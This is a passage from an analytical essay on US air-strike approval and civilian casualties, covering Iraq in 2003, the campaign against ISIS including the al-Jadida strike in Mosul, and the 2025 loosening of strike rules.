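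The Pentagon said it backed up the telephone data with other sources, which in several cases reportedly included informants. The results suggest that these sources added little. Each attack probably had no better than a one in twenty chance of killing its target. At those odds, if the attacks were independent of each other, fifty in a row would fail about 8 per cent of the time. At one in ten, that would happen only about once in 200 times.

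### Haste, intelligence and the value of the target

Lack of time clearly weakened the estimates of civilian harm, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the leaders survived. The al-Dura attack, which opened the war, took about five hours from the first call to the bombs, and the president himself asked whether it was feasible and how risky it was. The informant was still wrong, and the military later acknowledged that the bunker it had aimed at did not exist.

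Other quick strikes turned out much better. Human Rights Watch found no civilian deaths directly related to air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field, apart from those involving cluster bombs, and only one report of aircraft mistakenly hitting a civilian vehicle. The comparison is imperfect because many of these targets were in open country, where mistakes endanger fewer people. But it also matters that a pilot or a soldier can see a tank. In a later essay, Human Rights Watch blamed the strikes on leaders only partly on the reduced time to prepare, and largely on the imprecise methods of locating them. That seems right, since another hour would have helped mainly if somebody had used it to watch the house or question a second witness.

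The Basra strike is the best evidence that commanders also accepted more risk for an important target. The second bomb hit the intended building and was apparently a 500-pound weapon, the smallest guided bomb available. It still destroyed the houses on both sides, killing seventeen members of two families. Human Rights Watch inferred that the estimate had allowed for heavy civilian harm and that al-Majid's importance may have won approval for the attack. Nobody has published the estimate to confirm this. If the inference is correct, those who approved the attack knew it might kill many civilians, and haste does not explain the deaths.

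A leader's importance can justify more incidental harm under the rule of proportionality, if he is a lawful military target. But the chance of killing him surely matters too. If a strike would probably kill ten civilians and the leader is certainly in the house, about ten civilians would die for one leader. If there is only one chance in twenty that he is there, such strikes would kill an average of 200 civilians for each leader killed.

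Commanders continued the attacks without knowing the odds, though they could have learned from the results. Someone who expected one attack in four to succeed should have seriously doubted that estimate after twenty failures, because at that rate the chance of twenty failures in a row is only 0.3 per cent. Learning from the results required prompt reports of who had died, but a senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that battle damage assessment was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting.

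### The military's defence

When Human Rights Watch published its findings in December 2003, a Central Command spokesman replied that the military had used "precise methodology and extreme caution" in choosing targets and weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq* also quoted General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had called the vetting process "exquisite" that week when asked about children killed in Afghanistan. Neither man explained why the fifty strikes had failed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *OIF Strategic Lessons Learned* listed time-sensitive targeting, with its rules of engagement, among six high-performing capabilities that the armed forces should sustain.

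Some officers argued that the strikes worked even though they missed. Major Clint Hinote, who helped plan the al-Dura strike, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Saddam "was never a significant factor after that". Leaders who fear a bomb whenever they use a telephone probably command less well. But a ground invasion was overrunning the country at the same time, and Saddam had little left to command by the day of the al-Mansur strike.

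Legal assessments of the air campaign as a whole were much more favourable. In *Come the Revolution*, a legal review of air operations in Iraq, Major General Charles Dunlap credits guided weapons and restraint in choosing targets with helping the air forces to obey the law. He notes that even Human Rights Watch assessed the campaign largely favourably, though it strongly criticised cluster munitions and the attacks on leaders. Hospital records also suggest that ground fighting killed far more civilians than bombing did. But the law applies to each attack separately, so these findings do not settle whether the leadership strikes were lawful. Human Rights Watch thought that some may have been indiscriminate, and that persisting with them could amount to a failure to take all feasible precautions. It could not complete the proportionality test because it did not assess the military advantage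 of killing any particular leader.

The organisation recommended suspending such attacks until the military had corrected its intelligence and targeting failures. It wanted no strikes based solely on telephone intercepts, and none in crowded districts without highly reliable intelligence. It also suggested armed Predator drones as an alternative, because their crews can watch the target while attacking it. The air command had seven of them among its roughly 1,800 aircraft.

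## How strike approval moved down the ranks in the war against ISIS

The United States began bombing ISIS, which had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, on 8 August 2014. Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian troops did most of the ground fighting, with air support from an American-led coalition, and American commanders at first kept their own soldiers away from the front. Armed drones had been scarce in the 2003 war, but by 2014 watching drone video before a strike was routine. The officers who approved strikes therefore usually saw the battle on a screen.

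In the first year of the war against ISIS, very few officers could approve a strike that might kill a civilian. By early 2017, some American advisers working beside Iraqi brigades could approve air strikes themselves.

### Approvals in Tampa, 2014–15

Central Command set the casualty threshold at zero, so a strike needed a senior leader's approval if it might kill even one civilian, according to *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Wasser, Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Air Force. Military Times reported that nearly all strikes that put civilians at risk went to the four-star general at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. Benjamin Lambeth, who had earlier written RAND's study of Kosovo, gives much the same account in *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), but mentions only strikes that might cause "significant" civilian casualties.

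Wasser and colleagues also report that at one point only Lieutenant General James Terry, the three-star commander of the coalition's task force, held target engagement authority. The accounts are compatible if Terry approved strikes with an estimate of zero civilian deaths and sent the rest to Central Command in Tampa. He approved the attack on the Hawija bomb factory after analysts had found only a shed within reach of the bombs. Until April 2016, nobody below the one-star general in charge of a strike cell could approve a strike. Iraqi or Kurdish officials also had to agree to every strike on their territory.

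The coalition was in Iraq at the government's invitation, which Baghdad might have withdrawn over civilian deaths. Many officers blamed the White House for the threshold of zero, though senior Obama administration officials disputed this. Terry was also cautious because Iraqi troops were often close to the target. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Terry Describes Deliberate Targeting Procedures*, he warned that a careless coalition could be "precisely wrong" and hit them.

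The restrictions kept the coalition from bombing some ISIS targets. A retired officer told Military Times that soon after the bombing spread to Syria, commanders had located seven buildings in Raqqa that ISIS used as headquarters, but left them standing because they were too close to civilians. About 74 per cent of the coalition's attack missions in the first ten months returned without dropping a bomb, compared with 43 per cent in the next ten.

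Lambeth argues that the slow start prolonged the war by two years or more. Wasser and colleagues agree that high-level approval limited what aircraft could do, and that the coalition missed chances in the first weeks, when ISIS still moved in the open. But they add that the coalition began with no list of validated targets, too few drones and no ground force able to drive ISIS out of the cities. Their explanation seems more convincing for most of that year, because faster approval would not have helped crews that could not find targets.

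### MacFarland and the sliding scale

In September 2015 Central Command began to delegate more authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, Terry's successor. By Lambeth's account, MacFarland passed it on to the one-star generals who oversaw the strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil. The military did not discuss the change publicly until April 2016. Its spokesman in Baghdad, Colonel Steve Warren, said that the task force commander or his deputy could now decide on strikes that might kill civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. He also told reporters that lower-ranking officers could decide in some cases, depending on "how many civilians we believe are potentially at risk."

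Six Defense Department officials, speaking anonymously to Military Times that month, described a sliding scale of allowable civilian casualties based on the target's value and location. Commanders would accept more expected casualties if the strike prevented ISIS from causing greater harm. Before the change, they had accepted civilian casualties only in very limited cases. Now several areas had a limit of up to ten, and in parts of Ramadi, which Iraqi forces retook in late December 2015, the limit had at times been ten or more. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last only a few hours.

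Suppose a strike on a machine gunner in Ramadi is estimated to cause four civilian casualties. If the limit for his block is ten that afternoon, the commander there can approve the strike. If the gunner moves to a block where the limit is zero, or the permission expires, a strike with the same estimate needs approval from a higher level of command.

Some decisions stayed with higher headquarters. Central Command might still have to approve the most complex and potentially deadly strikes, and one official said the riskiest needed White House approval. Nobody published the thresholds for these referrals. A limit of ten was low compared with 2003, when only strikes above thirty went to Rumsfeld. The retired officer recalled limits as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007, and a limit of nine in Afghanistan in 2010.

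Warren gave two reasons for delegating. A militant leader driving along an open road might be gone before headquarters in Tampa replied. Headquarters had also seen some kinds of target, such as oil trucks, so often that it no longer needed to look at each one. Delegating those strikes is a sensible way to save a general's time if the cases are alike, but one oil truck may be on an empty road and another next to a market. The drivers were also often civilians, and the coalition had dropped leaflets warning them to run before it bombed the trucks.

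Warren said the change did "not translate to more civilian casualties", and a Pentagon spokesman said that targeting standards had not changed. The spokesman's claim is hard to reconcile with the six officials' account. If they were right, the coalition had raised the limit in some places as well as letting junior commanders apply it.

### Inside a strike cell

ABC News visited the Erbil operations centre in November 2015. Its report, carried by My Central Oregon as *Inside the US command center at the front lines of ISIS fight* (2015), described American and Kurdish officers making decisions together in a room full of screens showing drone video. Joint terminal attack controllers, who guide aircraft to a target and clear them to release weapons, were in the room with them. In earlier wars these controllers had usually worked at the front, but until late December 2016 orders kept both them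 and the commanders who approved strikes off the battlefield. They relied on drones to see the enemy and also to locate friendly troops, because messages from Iraqi and Syrian units were often vague or late.

Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in many parts of Iraq, explained the sequence to the Los Angeles Times (2017). A coalition member in the field could start a strike on a target he could see. Otherwise, the cell needed at least two forms of intelligence from different sources. Staff used surveillance video to look for civilians. If the coalition commander approved, an Iraqi official also had to agree, and Uribe said the Iraqis had sometimes refused. The controller made the final decision and could cancel or redirect the attack if, for instance, an unidentified person appeared. Uribe showed the newspaper a video of a militant pulling a child along in west Mosul. The coalition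 had considered a strike but decided against it because of the child.

Lawyers remained part of the process even in the fastest cases, the Pentagon's general counsel said in a talk reported by Just Security.

The Department of Defense's declassified *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2017), a review of a possible civilian casualty, uses video and the cell's chat log to reconstruct a strike in south-west Mosul in February 2017. A drone had spotted ISIS fighters collecting a small drone of their own, which they had been using to watch Iraqi troops across the river. The officer with engagement authority concluded that the men around the building were fighters, based on their handling of the drone, fires they had lit to make smoke, their behaviour and recent intelligence about the area.

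Nobody typed that conclusion into the chat to tell the team that was operating the American drone and studying its video. The team telephoned the Baghdad cell to ask which areas to watch, and then reported a man in a derelict building beside the target. The cell already counted him as a fighter and was more worried about women and children walking in nearby streets, so it delayed the strike until it was confident they would be safe. The strike destroyed the compound, and the drone's analysts reported the man as a possible civilian casualty.

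The reviewers rejected the report, mainly because the approving officer had already judged him to be a fighter. The officer may well have been right, but the analysts' opinion was useful because, unlike the analysts in the Belgrade embassy case, they had not been told what to see. After the strike, staff reminded the cell's controllers to pass on every such judgement. That should prevent confusion, but it also makes analysts less likely to disagree.

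Deliberate strikes were supposed to meet a stricter standard. Central Command required a set number of hours of uninterrupted drone video, and the count restarted if the video broke off. Wasser and colleagues report that target development and approval took four to six weeks, while ISIS had learned to move important facilities every two weeks in areas under attack. Major General Joseph Martin, who commanded the coalition's land forces in Iraq, therefore introduced a hybrid that staff called "deliberate-dynamic" targeting, in which his own headquarters developed the targets in 24 to 48 hours.

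An attack in west Mosul on 14 January 2017 seems to have followed this route. According to another Department of Defense *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2017), Martin's staff recommended a dynamic strike on two buildings they presented as an ISIS headquarters. He approved, and the cell changed the weapon plan to suit the aircraft available. About 45 minutes of drone surveillance showed no civilians, and the strike followed the same day.

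A United Nations report said that an attack on a local ISIS leader that day had brought down the targeted building and the house next door, killing 19 people. The military's reviewers linked this attack to the military's strike but found too little evidence that any civilian had died. Forty-five minutes of video can show people coming and going but would miss a family that stayed indoors. There was also little reason to hurry, since ISIS had apparently controlled the buildings for eleven months.

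Longer surveillance did not always establish whether civilians were present either. In June 2016 coalition aircraft destroyed convoys leaving Fallujah. Military Times' *Inside the anti-Islamic State air campaign command center* (2016) reported that approval came only after drones had watched for hours to make sure no civilians were in the vehicles. But Wasser and colleagues think the fighters had probably brought their families. In the evening convoy, at least, the coalition stopped the leading vehicles and let the passengers run before destroying the rest.

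### The directive of December 2016

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend took over from MacFarland in 2016. About a year after the first delegation, he let colonels in the Baghdad and Erbil cells approve strikes. In Lambeth's view, this finally provided enough officers to approve strikes day and night. But the cells were still some distance from the battle. By December the Iraqi advance into eastern Mosul had slowed, and Iraq's best units were losing many men.

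On 26 December Townsend issued a directive that sent more coalition troops forward with Iraqi units and gave engagement authority to American combat advisers who had their own controllers. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, confirmed that some troops could now call in air strikes "without going through a strike cell", according to Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017).

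The same report describes a case from February 2017, when Lieutenant Colonel James Browning was in an abandoned house south of Mosul, working with officers of an Iraqi division advancing on the west of the city. His counterpart, Brigadier General Walid Khalifa, telephoned to say that the Iraqis were under mortar fire and gave a rough location. Browning phoned coalition colleagues at a nearby forward base and asked them to find the mortar with aerial surveillance and destroy it. A few months earlier, he said, the request would have gone "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

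No published source gives the number of expected civilian casualties that an adviser could accept. The coalition said only that the directive covered "certain strikes". The Cipher Brief's educated guess was that these were strikes with a high risk of civilian harm, which had previously needed Townsend's approval. An Iraqi officer who could approve strikes himself told the Los Angeles Times (2017) in July that bridges and other infrastructure still needed approval from higher up.

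In May 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis delegated even more authority. In one secret American strike cell working in Syria, the senior enlisted soldier on duty gained the power to order strikes, according to *NYT*, The Week's summary of a New York Times investigation.

The Baghdad cell was still needed after the directive. Wasser and colleagues found that most strikes still went through the cells, which controlled the airspace and could coordinate more aircraft than an adviser. Advisers used their new power mainly to fire artillery at ISIS's guns, and sometimes to authorise air strikes.

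### Knowledge near the front

The military's best argument for the directive was that Iraqi soldiers were dying while their requests went through Baghdad. Dorrian said the new procedure kept precision very high and made support more responsive. Browning said that spending time with his Iraqi counterpart helped him better understand how to use the limited weapons he had.

Human Rights Watch objected to the change in March 2017. The Baghdad cell had checked that the enemy was present, told crews about the area and recommended how to attack. Human Rights Watch argued that without the cell, aircraft could bomb crowded districts with less information, less time to count the civilians and less advice on weapons. It also questioned how the coalition checked what its partners reported. It accepted that trained controllers still had to clear each strike, but a controller with bad information could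 clear a bad strike. Its Washington director, Sarah Margon, said there were now fewer "U.S. eyes on the target".

Browning's call supports part of each argument. He knew what the Iraqi division was trying to do and how urgently it needed help, which an officer in Baghdad might not have known. But he couldn't see the mortar or who was in the houses around it. For that he needed the same kind of aerial video that the cell used, so being closer to the front did not improve his view of the civilians.

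Figures from Wasser and colleagues suggest that surveillance roughly kept up with the bombing. From August 2014 to March 2016, the coalition each month flew an average of about 700 surveillance missions and released about 2,090 weapons. Over the next sixteen months, the monthly averages rose to about 1,160 missions and 3,230 weapons, so surveillance grew by 66 per cent and bombing by 55 per cent. This counts against a general shortage of surveillance, but not against Human Rights Watch's narrower point, because the totals include crewed aircraft and missions with other purposes, and do not show how long anyone watched a particular house before an adviser called a strike on it.

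### Rules or procedures

The dispute over the directive became serious after an American strike killed more than a hundred civilians in al-Jadida, a district of west Mosul, on 17 March 2017. Reporters asked whether the coalition had relaxed its rules of engagement, and officials gave different answers.

Dorrian had already confirmed to the Associated Press in February that the December directive adjusted the rules. On 24 March a Pentagon spokesman, Captain Jeff Davis, told the New York Times that there had been "no loosening". The Washington Times (2017) reported that Townsend then acknowledged "relatively minor adjustments", but said that Central Command had approved them and that they had played no part in the rise in civilian casualties. The next day General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, told Congress that "we have not relaxed the rules of engagement", but also that commanders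 could now delegate control of air power "down to the tactical edge" (The Washington Times, 2017). Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* collected several of these statements and included a journalist's account that Browning's spokesman had told him the rules had stayed the same and only the procedures were different.

Most of these statements are compatible if "rules" means the conditions for opening fire and "procedures" means who decides whether a strike meets them. Townsend's spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, undermined that distinction on 30 March. He said the December change was to the rules of engagement and let Townsend delegate approval of certain strikes. He added that every strike still had to meet the same standard and have the approval of a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer.

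The Pentagon's definition supports Scrocca's wording. Its law of war manual, quoted by The Cipher Brief, defines rules of engagement as directives that set the "circumstances and limitations" under which American forces fight, and a requirement to get a general's approval is surely a limitation.

How delegation affects the decision matters more than what it is called. The manual says that senior commanders are likely to have a better understanding of the wider campaign, and so of a strike's military advantage, and that they have more resources for extra precautions. The Cipher Brief concluded that the coalition had given up some of these benefits for speed, which it considered lawful and rational. It seems right about the law, since an adviser must obey the same rule of proportionality as a general, but that rule leaves a great deal to judgement. An adviser on the phone with an Iraqi counterpart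 who is under fire may judge the same strike differently from someone in Baghdad who has never met that counterpart.

There is some evidence that people near the fighting noticed a practical change. An Iraqi special forces officer described a "noticeable relaxing" of the rules since President Trump took office in January 2017, according to The War Zone's *A Higher-Risk US Strategy to Rout ISIS From Mosul Emerges*. This is one officer's account, and the directive was issued nearly a month before Trump's inauguration.

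### Wider authority in 2025

In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive during a meeting in Germany with the leaders of US Africa Command. It gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields, and widened the range of people they could target. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* first reported the directive, and Hegseth confirmed it on social media with the word "Correct".

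Under President Biden, some prominent strikes needed approval from senior officials at the White House and the Pentagon. After the Trump administration loosened the rules, commanders no longer had to ask Washington case by case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* said that high-ranking officers could order strikes without White House approval if the targets already had an official terrorist designation. The official said slow responses to time-sensitive targets were part of the reason for the change. A White House spokesman told The Spokesman-Review that "Biden-era bureaucracy" would no longer get in the way.

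Approval had once been very slow. A leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 described a process in which seven decision-makers, including the president, each had to approve a strike. A strike also required two independent forms of intelligence and no contradictory evidence. A designation made in advance can replace only part of this process because, like the criteria for attacking Iraq's leaders in 2003, it does not show who is in a particular car.

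The strongest reason for the Mosul directive, that friendly troops were under fire, also applies less to the 2025 change. Africa Command's regional headquarters could already authorise strikes, without asking the White House, to defend American or partner forces in imminent danger. The change mainly affects deliberate strikes, where there is more often time to ask. A senior Defense Department official told CBS News that the faster process might weaken terrorist groups sooner but inherently raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties. It was not clear whether the 2025 change applied to American commands outside Africa.

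## The al-Jadida strike in Mosul, March 2017

At 8:24 a.m. on 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in al-Jadida, a crowded district of west Mosul, to kill two ISIS snipers. The house collapsed on the families sheltering in it. At least 105 civilians died, the most the coalition had confirmed for any strike in the war up to then. American investigators concluded that ISIS had put explosives in the building and that the explosives, rather than the bomb, had brought it down. Survivors and neighbours said there were no explosives in the house.

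### Twenty-four minutes

Isler (2017), the air force brigadier general who led the American inquiry, reconstructed the morning in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*. The Iraqi troops belonged to the Counter Terrorism Service, special forces that the Americans had trained. They had held the same front line for three days against 35 to 40 ISIS fighters, who attacked them daily with car bombs and suicide bombers.

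At about seven the Iraqis began a planned advance. Their observers saw two snipers firing effectively at the soldiers from the second storey of a house and asked for an air strike. The battalion and brigade commanders agreed. An Iraqi air controller prepared the request with coalition advisers and sent it to the strike cell in Erbil.

Staff there checked the intelligence on ISIS in the surrounding streets, past reports of how many civilians lived in the area, and the distance to friendly troops. The officer with target engagement authority chose a GBU-38, a satellite-guided bomb containing 192 pounds of explosive. A delayed fuze was meant to confine the damage to the second storey. Copp reported in *Pentagon* (2017) that the Iraqis had asked for help at about eight o'clock, so the process took roughly 24 minutes. The strike was the sixth of 81 times the coalition used weapons in support of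 the Iraqi operation that day.

Isler counted 101 dead civilians in the house and four next door, as well as both snipers. Another 36 people may have been there, but he could not establish what happened to them. A man who helped dig told Human Rights Watch that he and the rescue workers had pulled out at least 100 bodies and that relatives were looking for 37 more, which closely matches Isler's figures. Rescue teams reported more than 200 bodies from the wider area, according to the Associated Press' *Iraqis demand 'justice' after US probe into Mosul strike*. Some residents gave much higher totals, which Airwars thinks may combine several days of violence.

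### The families in the house

The house belonged to Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, a businessman known in the neighbourhood for his generosity, who lived there with his family of 14. On 9 March ISIS fighters ordered at least 45 families out of a four-block area, and Abu Tawfiq took in whoever came. Human Rights Watch's witness said about 140 people had arrived by 15 March, many of them in two basement rooms of about four metres by five. People thought the house was the strongest building in the neighbourhood. Isler told Air Force Times (2017) that its walls were up to 31 inches thick.

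The coalition had seen ISIS evict families from the district, but it did not find out where they had gone. By Isler's account, the position in Erbil just before the strike was as follows:

| Subject | What the approver knew or assumed | What the approver did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Two snipers were hitting Iraqi troops in a district that ISIS controlled | ISIS had put a large quantity of explosives in the house |
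| Civilians | Iraqi observers had seen none in the area of the advance | More than 100 people were on the lower floors |
| Building | The bomb would pierce the roof and damage mainly the second storey | A much larger explosion would bring the building down |

Officials gave several reasons why nobody had seen the families. A coalition spokesman told the Associated Press that bad weather had prevented aerial surveillance for two days before the strike, and fog had prevented it on the day. NBC News' *U.S. Airstrike Killed Over 100 Civilians in Mosul, Pentagon Says* reported that the Iraqis watched from a single vantage point and could not see every entrance. ISIS had also knocked holes through the walls between houses, so people could move between them without going outside.

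The weather explains only part of this, because officials blamed it for the gap from 15 March onwards, and most of the families had probably arrived by then. Isler writes that the approver positively identified the snipers, but without aerial video that identification must have depended on the Iraqi observers. The Baghdad cell used surveillance video to look for civilians, but the Erbil cell could not do so here. The bomb could still be dropped in the fog because satellite guidance works through cloud.

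Isler concluded that the approver could not have predicted that civilians were in the house. It seems the approver could not have predicted a crowd of more than a hundred, but could have predicted that some civilians might be there. *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (CIVIC and InterAction, 2017), the record of a discussion among officials and aid groups, reports that west Mosul had 750,000 to 800,000 residents when the battle for it began, and that the Iraqi government had at first told them to stay at home. Even if no evicted family had come to the house, its owner's family might have been there.

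A strike in the same neighbourhood three days earlier had killed 27 civilians in a building next to an ISIS fighting position. Airwars records that the coalition accepted responsibility for those deaths only in September, so the Erbil cell may not have known about them on 17 March.

The assumption that the building would contain the blast also had a weakness. Its thick walls would help to contain a bomb that exploded upstairs, but they were also why frightened people had chosen the house. Confining the damage to the second storey would not have protected any civilians on that floor.

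### The evidence for a second explosion

The bomb went through the northern end of the roof almost vertically, but investigators found the crater and the main structural damage at the southern end. Weapons experts calculated that a GBU-38 alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the structure, all at the front of the second floor. They estimated that the other charge contained more than four times as much explosive as the bomb, or over 768 pounds. Isler told reporters it was 1,000 pounds. Samples from the site also contained nitroglycerin and PETN, an explosive used in detonating cord, neither of which matched the bomb's filling.

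The explosive residue is the weakest part of this evidence. ISIS had been using car bombs and improvised explosives in the district for days, and rescuers had disturbed the rubble, so the traces could have come from elsewhere.

The crater is better evidence, because a bomb that explodes under the roof at one end of a house is unlikely to leave a crater at the other. But Isler's summary contains no measurements, and witnesses disagreed about the size of the building. The Associated Press' *Witnesses* (2017) gives its area as about 200 square metres including the basement, while Human Rights Watch's witness called it very large. If the house was small, its two ends might have been only ten metres apart.

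Some of the official details also conflict. Isler places the snipers in the south-west corner of the second storey but says the bomb entered at the north. Officials told NBC News that it hit exactly where the snipers were, at the front of the house. Isler's summary places the ISIS explosives on the second storey, but MPR News' *U.S.: More than 100 civilians killed in Iraq bombing in March* (2017), an account of his telephone briefing, places them on the lower floors. These may be slips, but they matter because the location of the damage is the main argument for a second explosion.

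Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Votel, the head of Central Command, had told Congress the inquiry was looking closely at the bomb's fuzing. If the bomb had exploded too late, it might have reached the lower floors first. Isler found that it exploded as it came through the roof.

### What the witnesses said

Seven witnesses told the Associated Press that ISIS had not rigged the house or forced anyone into it. Ali Zanoun, one of two survivors from inside the house, lay under the rubble for five days and lost more than twenty members of his family. He said armed men had never been in the house. Khaled, who had left the previous afternoon because of the crowding, asked whether it made sense that he would stay in a house with explosives. A next-door neighbour had visited on the last evening and seen no militants.

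After the Pentagon published its findings, more residents told the Associated Press there had been no explosives. One said a sniper had climbed onto the roof, come straight down again and left within minutes of the strike.

The denial that fighters were ever in the building is probably too sweeping. A survivor told Human Rights Watch that he saw one ISIS fighter pass through it at about 8:15, and another witness said fighters used the holes in its walls. Explosives weighing 800 or 1,000 pounds take up less than a cubic metre, so fighters could have brought them in through the holes after most of the witnesses had left. It is harder to see how they could have hidden explosives on the second storey, since, according to Zanoun, the men were staying on the two upper floors.

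Iraqi officers also described an ISIS explosion, but their accounts differ from the American one. IBTimes UK's *US-led coalition air strikes that killed scores of civilians in Mosul* quoted a counter-terrorism colonel who said his side had asked for a strike on a car bomb, which exploded and destroyed one or two houses. The Iraqi military then denied that an air strike had hit the house, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. A commander who had inspected the site told Human Rights Watch that he had seen signs of TNT and that an internal explosion had caused the damage. Iraqi troops had requested the strike, which gave their officers a motive to blame ISIS.

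A second explosion still seems more likely than not, because one bomb exploding just under the roof would not normally bring down a thick-walled building and kill nearly everyone on the floors below. The neighbours' testimony about a blast and fire does not rule out two explosions a fraction of a second apart.

The physical evidence comes from the forces that requested and carried out the strike. Isler was the deputy commander for air in the land forces command, and he reported his findings to that command. His team of 18 visited the site three times and interviewed civilians, journalists and two human rights groups. Iraqi forces turned Human Rights Watch away on 26 March. A critic quoted by Rudaw suspected "whitewashing" and called for an international inquiry.

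### Whether it was a trap

Isler went further than his summary when he spoke to reporters. He said ISIS had deliberately fired from the house to draw an air strike and kill the civilians inside, and pointed out that larger buildings nearby offered snipers better views. The Associated Press's witnesses had used much the same fact to argue that no sniper would have chosen the house.

Isler also relied on a warning. He said that at 4 p.m. the day before the strike, ISIS fighters told the next-door neighbour to leave and said that whatever happened to him would not be their fault. But he said they also told the neighbour they would treat him as an enemy if he left his house. The owner of a smaller damaged house gave Human Rights Watch a different account. He said that at about 9 p.m. that day, a fighter told him and the owner of the large house that everyone should go deeper into ISIS territory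 before morning.

If the second version is right, the warning is evidence against a trap, since fighters who wanted the families to die there would hardly have told them to leave. ISIS often forced residents back from streets it was about to lose. Officials told NBC News that investigators could not determine whether ISIS had rigged the building to collapse or was just storing explosives in it.

Townsend, the coalition's commander, had said on 28 March that it "sure looks like" ISIS had gathered the civilians there. Gibbons-Neff noted in *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul* that the investigation contradicted him by finding that a neighbour had invited them. Isler told reporters he believed the residents were no longer free to leave in the final hours, but he inferred this from what had happened next door.

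Amnesty International argued that the strike was wrong whether or not there was a second explosion, because the danger a 500-pound bomb posed to civilians was clearly excessive for two snipers. Isler replied in effect that the snipers would have caused unacceptable Iraqi losses and that the approver expected damage only to the second storey. The dispute depends on what the approver should have expected, because the choice of weapon is easy to defend if the house was probably empty but much harder if a family was probably at home.

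The explosives were also partly foreseeable. Coalition intelligence had seen ISIS planting bombs and preparing car bombs in the district, so an ISIS fighting position might well contain explosives. As at Hawija, the standard casualty estimate would have left out a secondary explosion.

### Who approved the strike

Isler does not give the approver's name or rank. Uribe, the general who approved strikes from Baghdad, told the Los Angeles Times that Mosul was outside his territory and that he had not approved this one. The Erbil centre was also the target engagement authority for seven strikes on west Mosul on 25 May, according to a declassified file that Airwars (2022) published. By March 2017 colonels in Erbil could approve strikes, as one-star generals could, so the approver may have held either rank.

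Coalition advisers helped to plan the strike, but it still went through the cell, which reviewed it and chose the bomb. Human Rights Watch feared that some strikes would bypass the cells after the December 2016 directive.

Before the formal investigation began, Townsend said that the rule changes were not a factor. In a briefing the same week, published by the Department of Defense (2017), he would say only that there was "at least a fair chance" that the coalition was responsible. When the investigation began, a spokesman said that it would be able to examine strike procedures, according to Cronk (2017), in *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths Go To Formal Investigation*. Isler does not mention the December directive in his published summary, so outsiders cannot check Townsend's statement against the findings.

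Townsend was probably right that a more senior approver would have made the same decision. A general in Baghdad or Tampa would have had the same report from Iraqi observers, and no video. A casualty threshold would not have helped either, because nobody in the chain expected civilian deaths.

An incident twelve days later supports this. CENTCOM's *March 29th, West Mosul, Iraq* (2017), a video cut from almost two hours of drone footage, shows ISIS fighters setting up a firing position in a compound with civilians in it. The fighters shot at advancing Iraqi troops, but the coalition did not strike because it could see the civilians. This is only one case, and the military chose to publish it while under heavy criticism. Officers may also have been more cautious by then. Still, the most obvious difference from 17 March was that the coalition could see the civilians from the air.

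Senior commanders' greater resources were of little use in 24 minutes with soldiers under fire. But before that morning, they could have delayed the advance until drones could see the district, or told the cells to treat houses there as occupied until somebody had checked. The Iraqis advanced as planned after two days without aerial surveillance, and the Erbil cell had to judge each request with the information it had.

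### Changes, accountability and payments

The coalition flew far fewer missions over Mosul in April, according to Airwars data that Gibbons-Neff cites. Isler said the coalition had changed some of its tactics but would not describe them. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded American air forces in the region, told Air Force Times crews had begun to use several layers of drones to find targets and had borrowed methods from the fight against ISIS in the Libyan city of Sirte. More drones address the gap in surveillance, but only when the weather doesn't block their view.

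The investigators recommended creating a team to work with Iraqi rescue workers on assessing civilian casualties, and Isler said the coalition had set up a full-time one. Such a team can find out sooner who has died, but it does not check houses before a strike.

Isler found that the person who approved the strike had followed the rules of engagement and the law of war, and he faulted nobody in the coalition. The United States accepted responsibility for the strike but blamed ISIS for most of the deaths.

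When the findings came out in May, the coalition had paid the families nothing. An official told NBC News that the military would make condolence payments if relatives could substantiate their claims, which had rarely happened in this war. The provincial council wanted the United States and other countries to rebuild the victims' homes. Ali Idriss, who lived within sight of the ruins, told the Associated Press that an apology was important, but that justice would be money for the neighbourhood to rebuild.

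## Strikes approved as self-defence: Raqqa and Baghuz

The request to bomb the snipers in al-Jadida went through a strike cell, even though Iraqi soldiers were under fire. American forces could also use a shorter approval process by calling a strike self-defence. A secret task force in Syria came to use this process for most of its strikes, including its bombing of a crowded camp near the town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019.

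### The right to skip the queue

The right of self-defence comes from the standing rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issue with the defense secretary's approval. Under these rules, unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their units against "a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". This unit self-defence also covers other American forces nearby. Collective self-defence, which protects partner forces such as the Iraqi army, needs authorisation from a higher authority. The president had given that authorisation for the fighting in Syria.

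A hostile act is usually obvious, because someone is shooting. Judging hostile intent requires predicting an attack, and the more broadly intent is interpreted, the more strikes the rule allows. According to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), a car driving miles from friendly forces could in some cases count as showing hostile intent.

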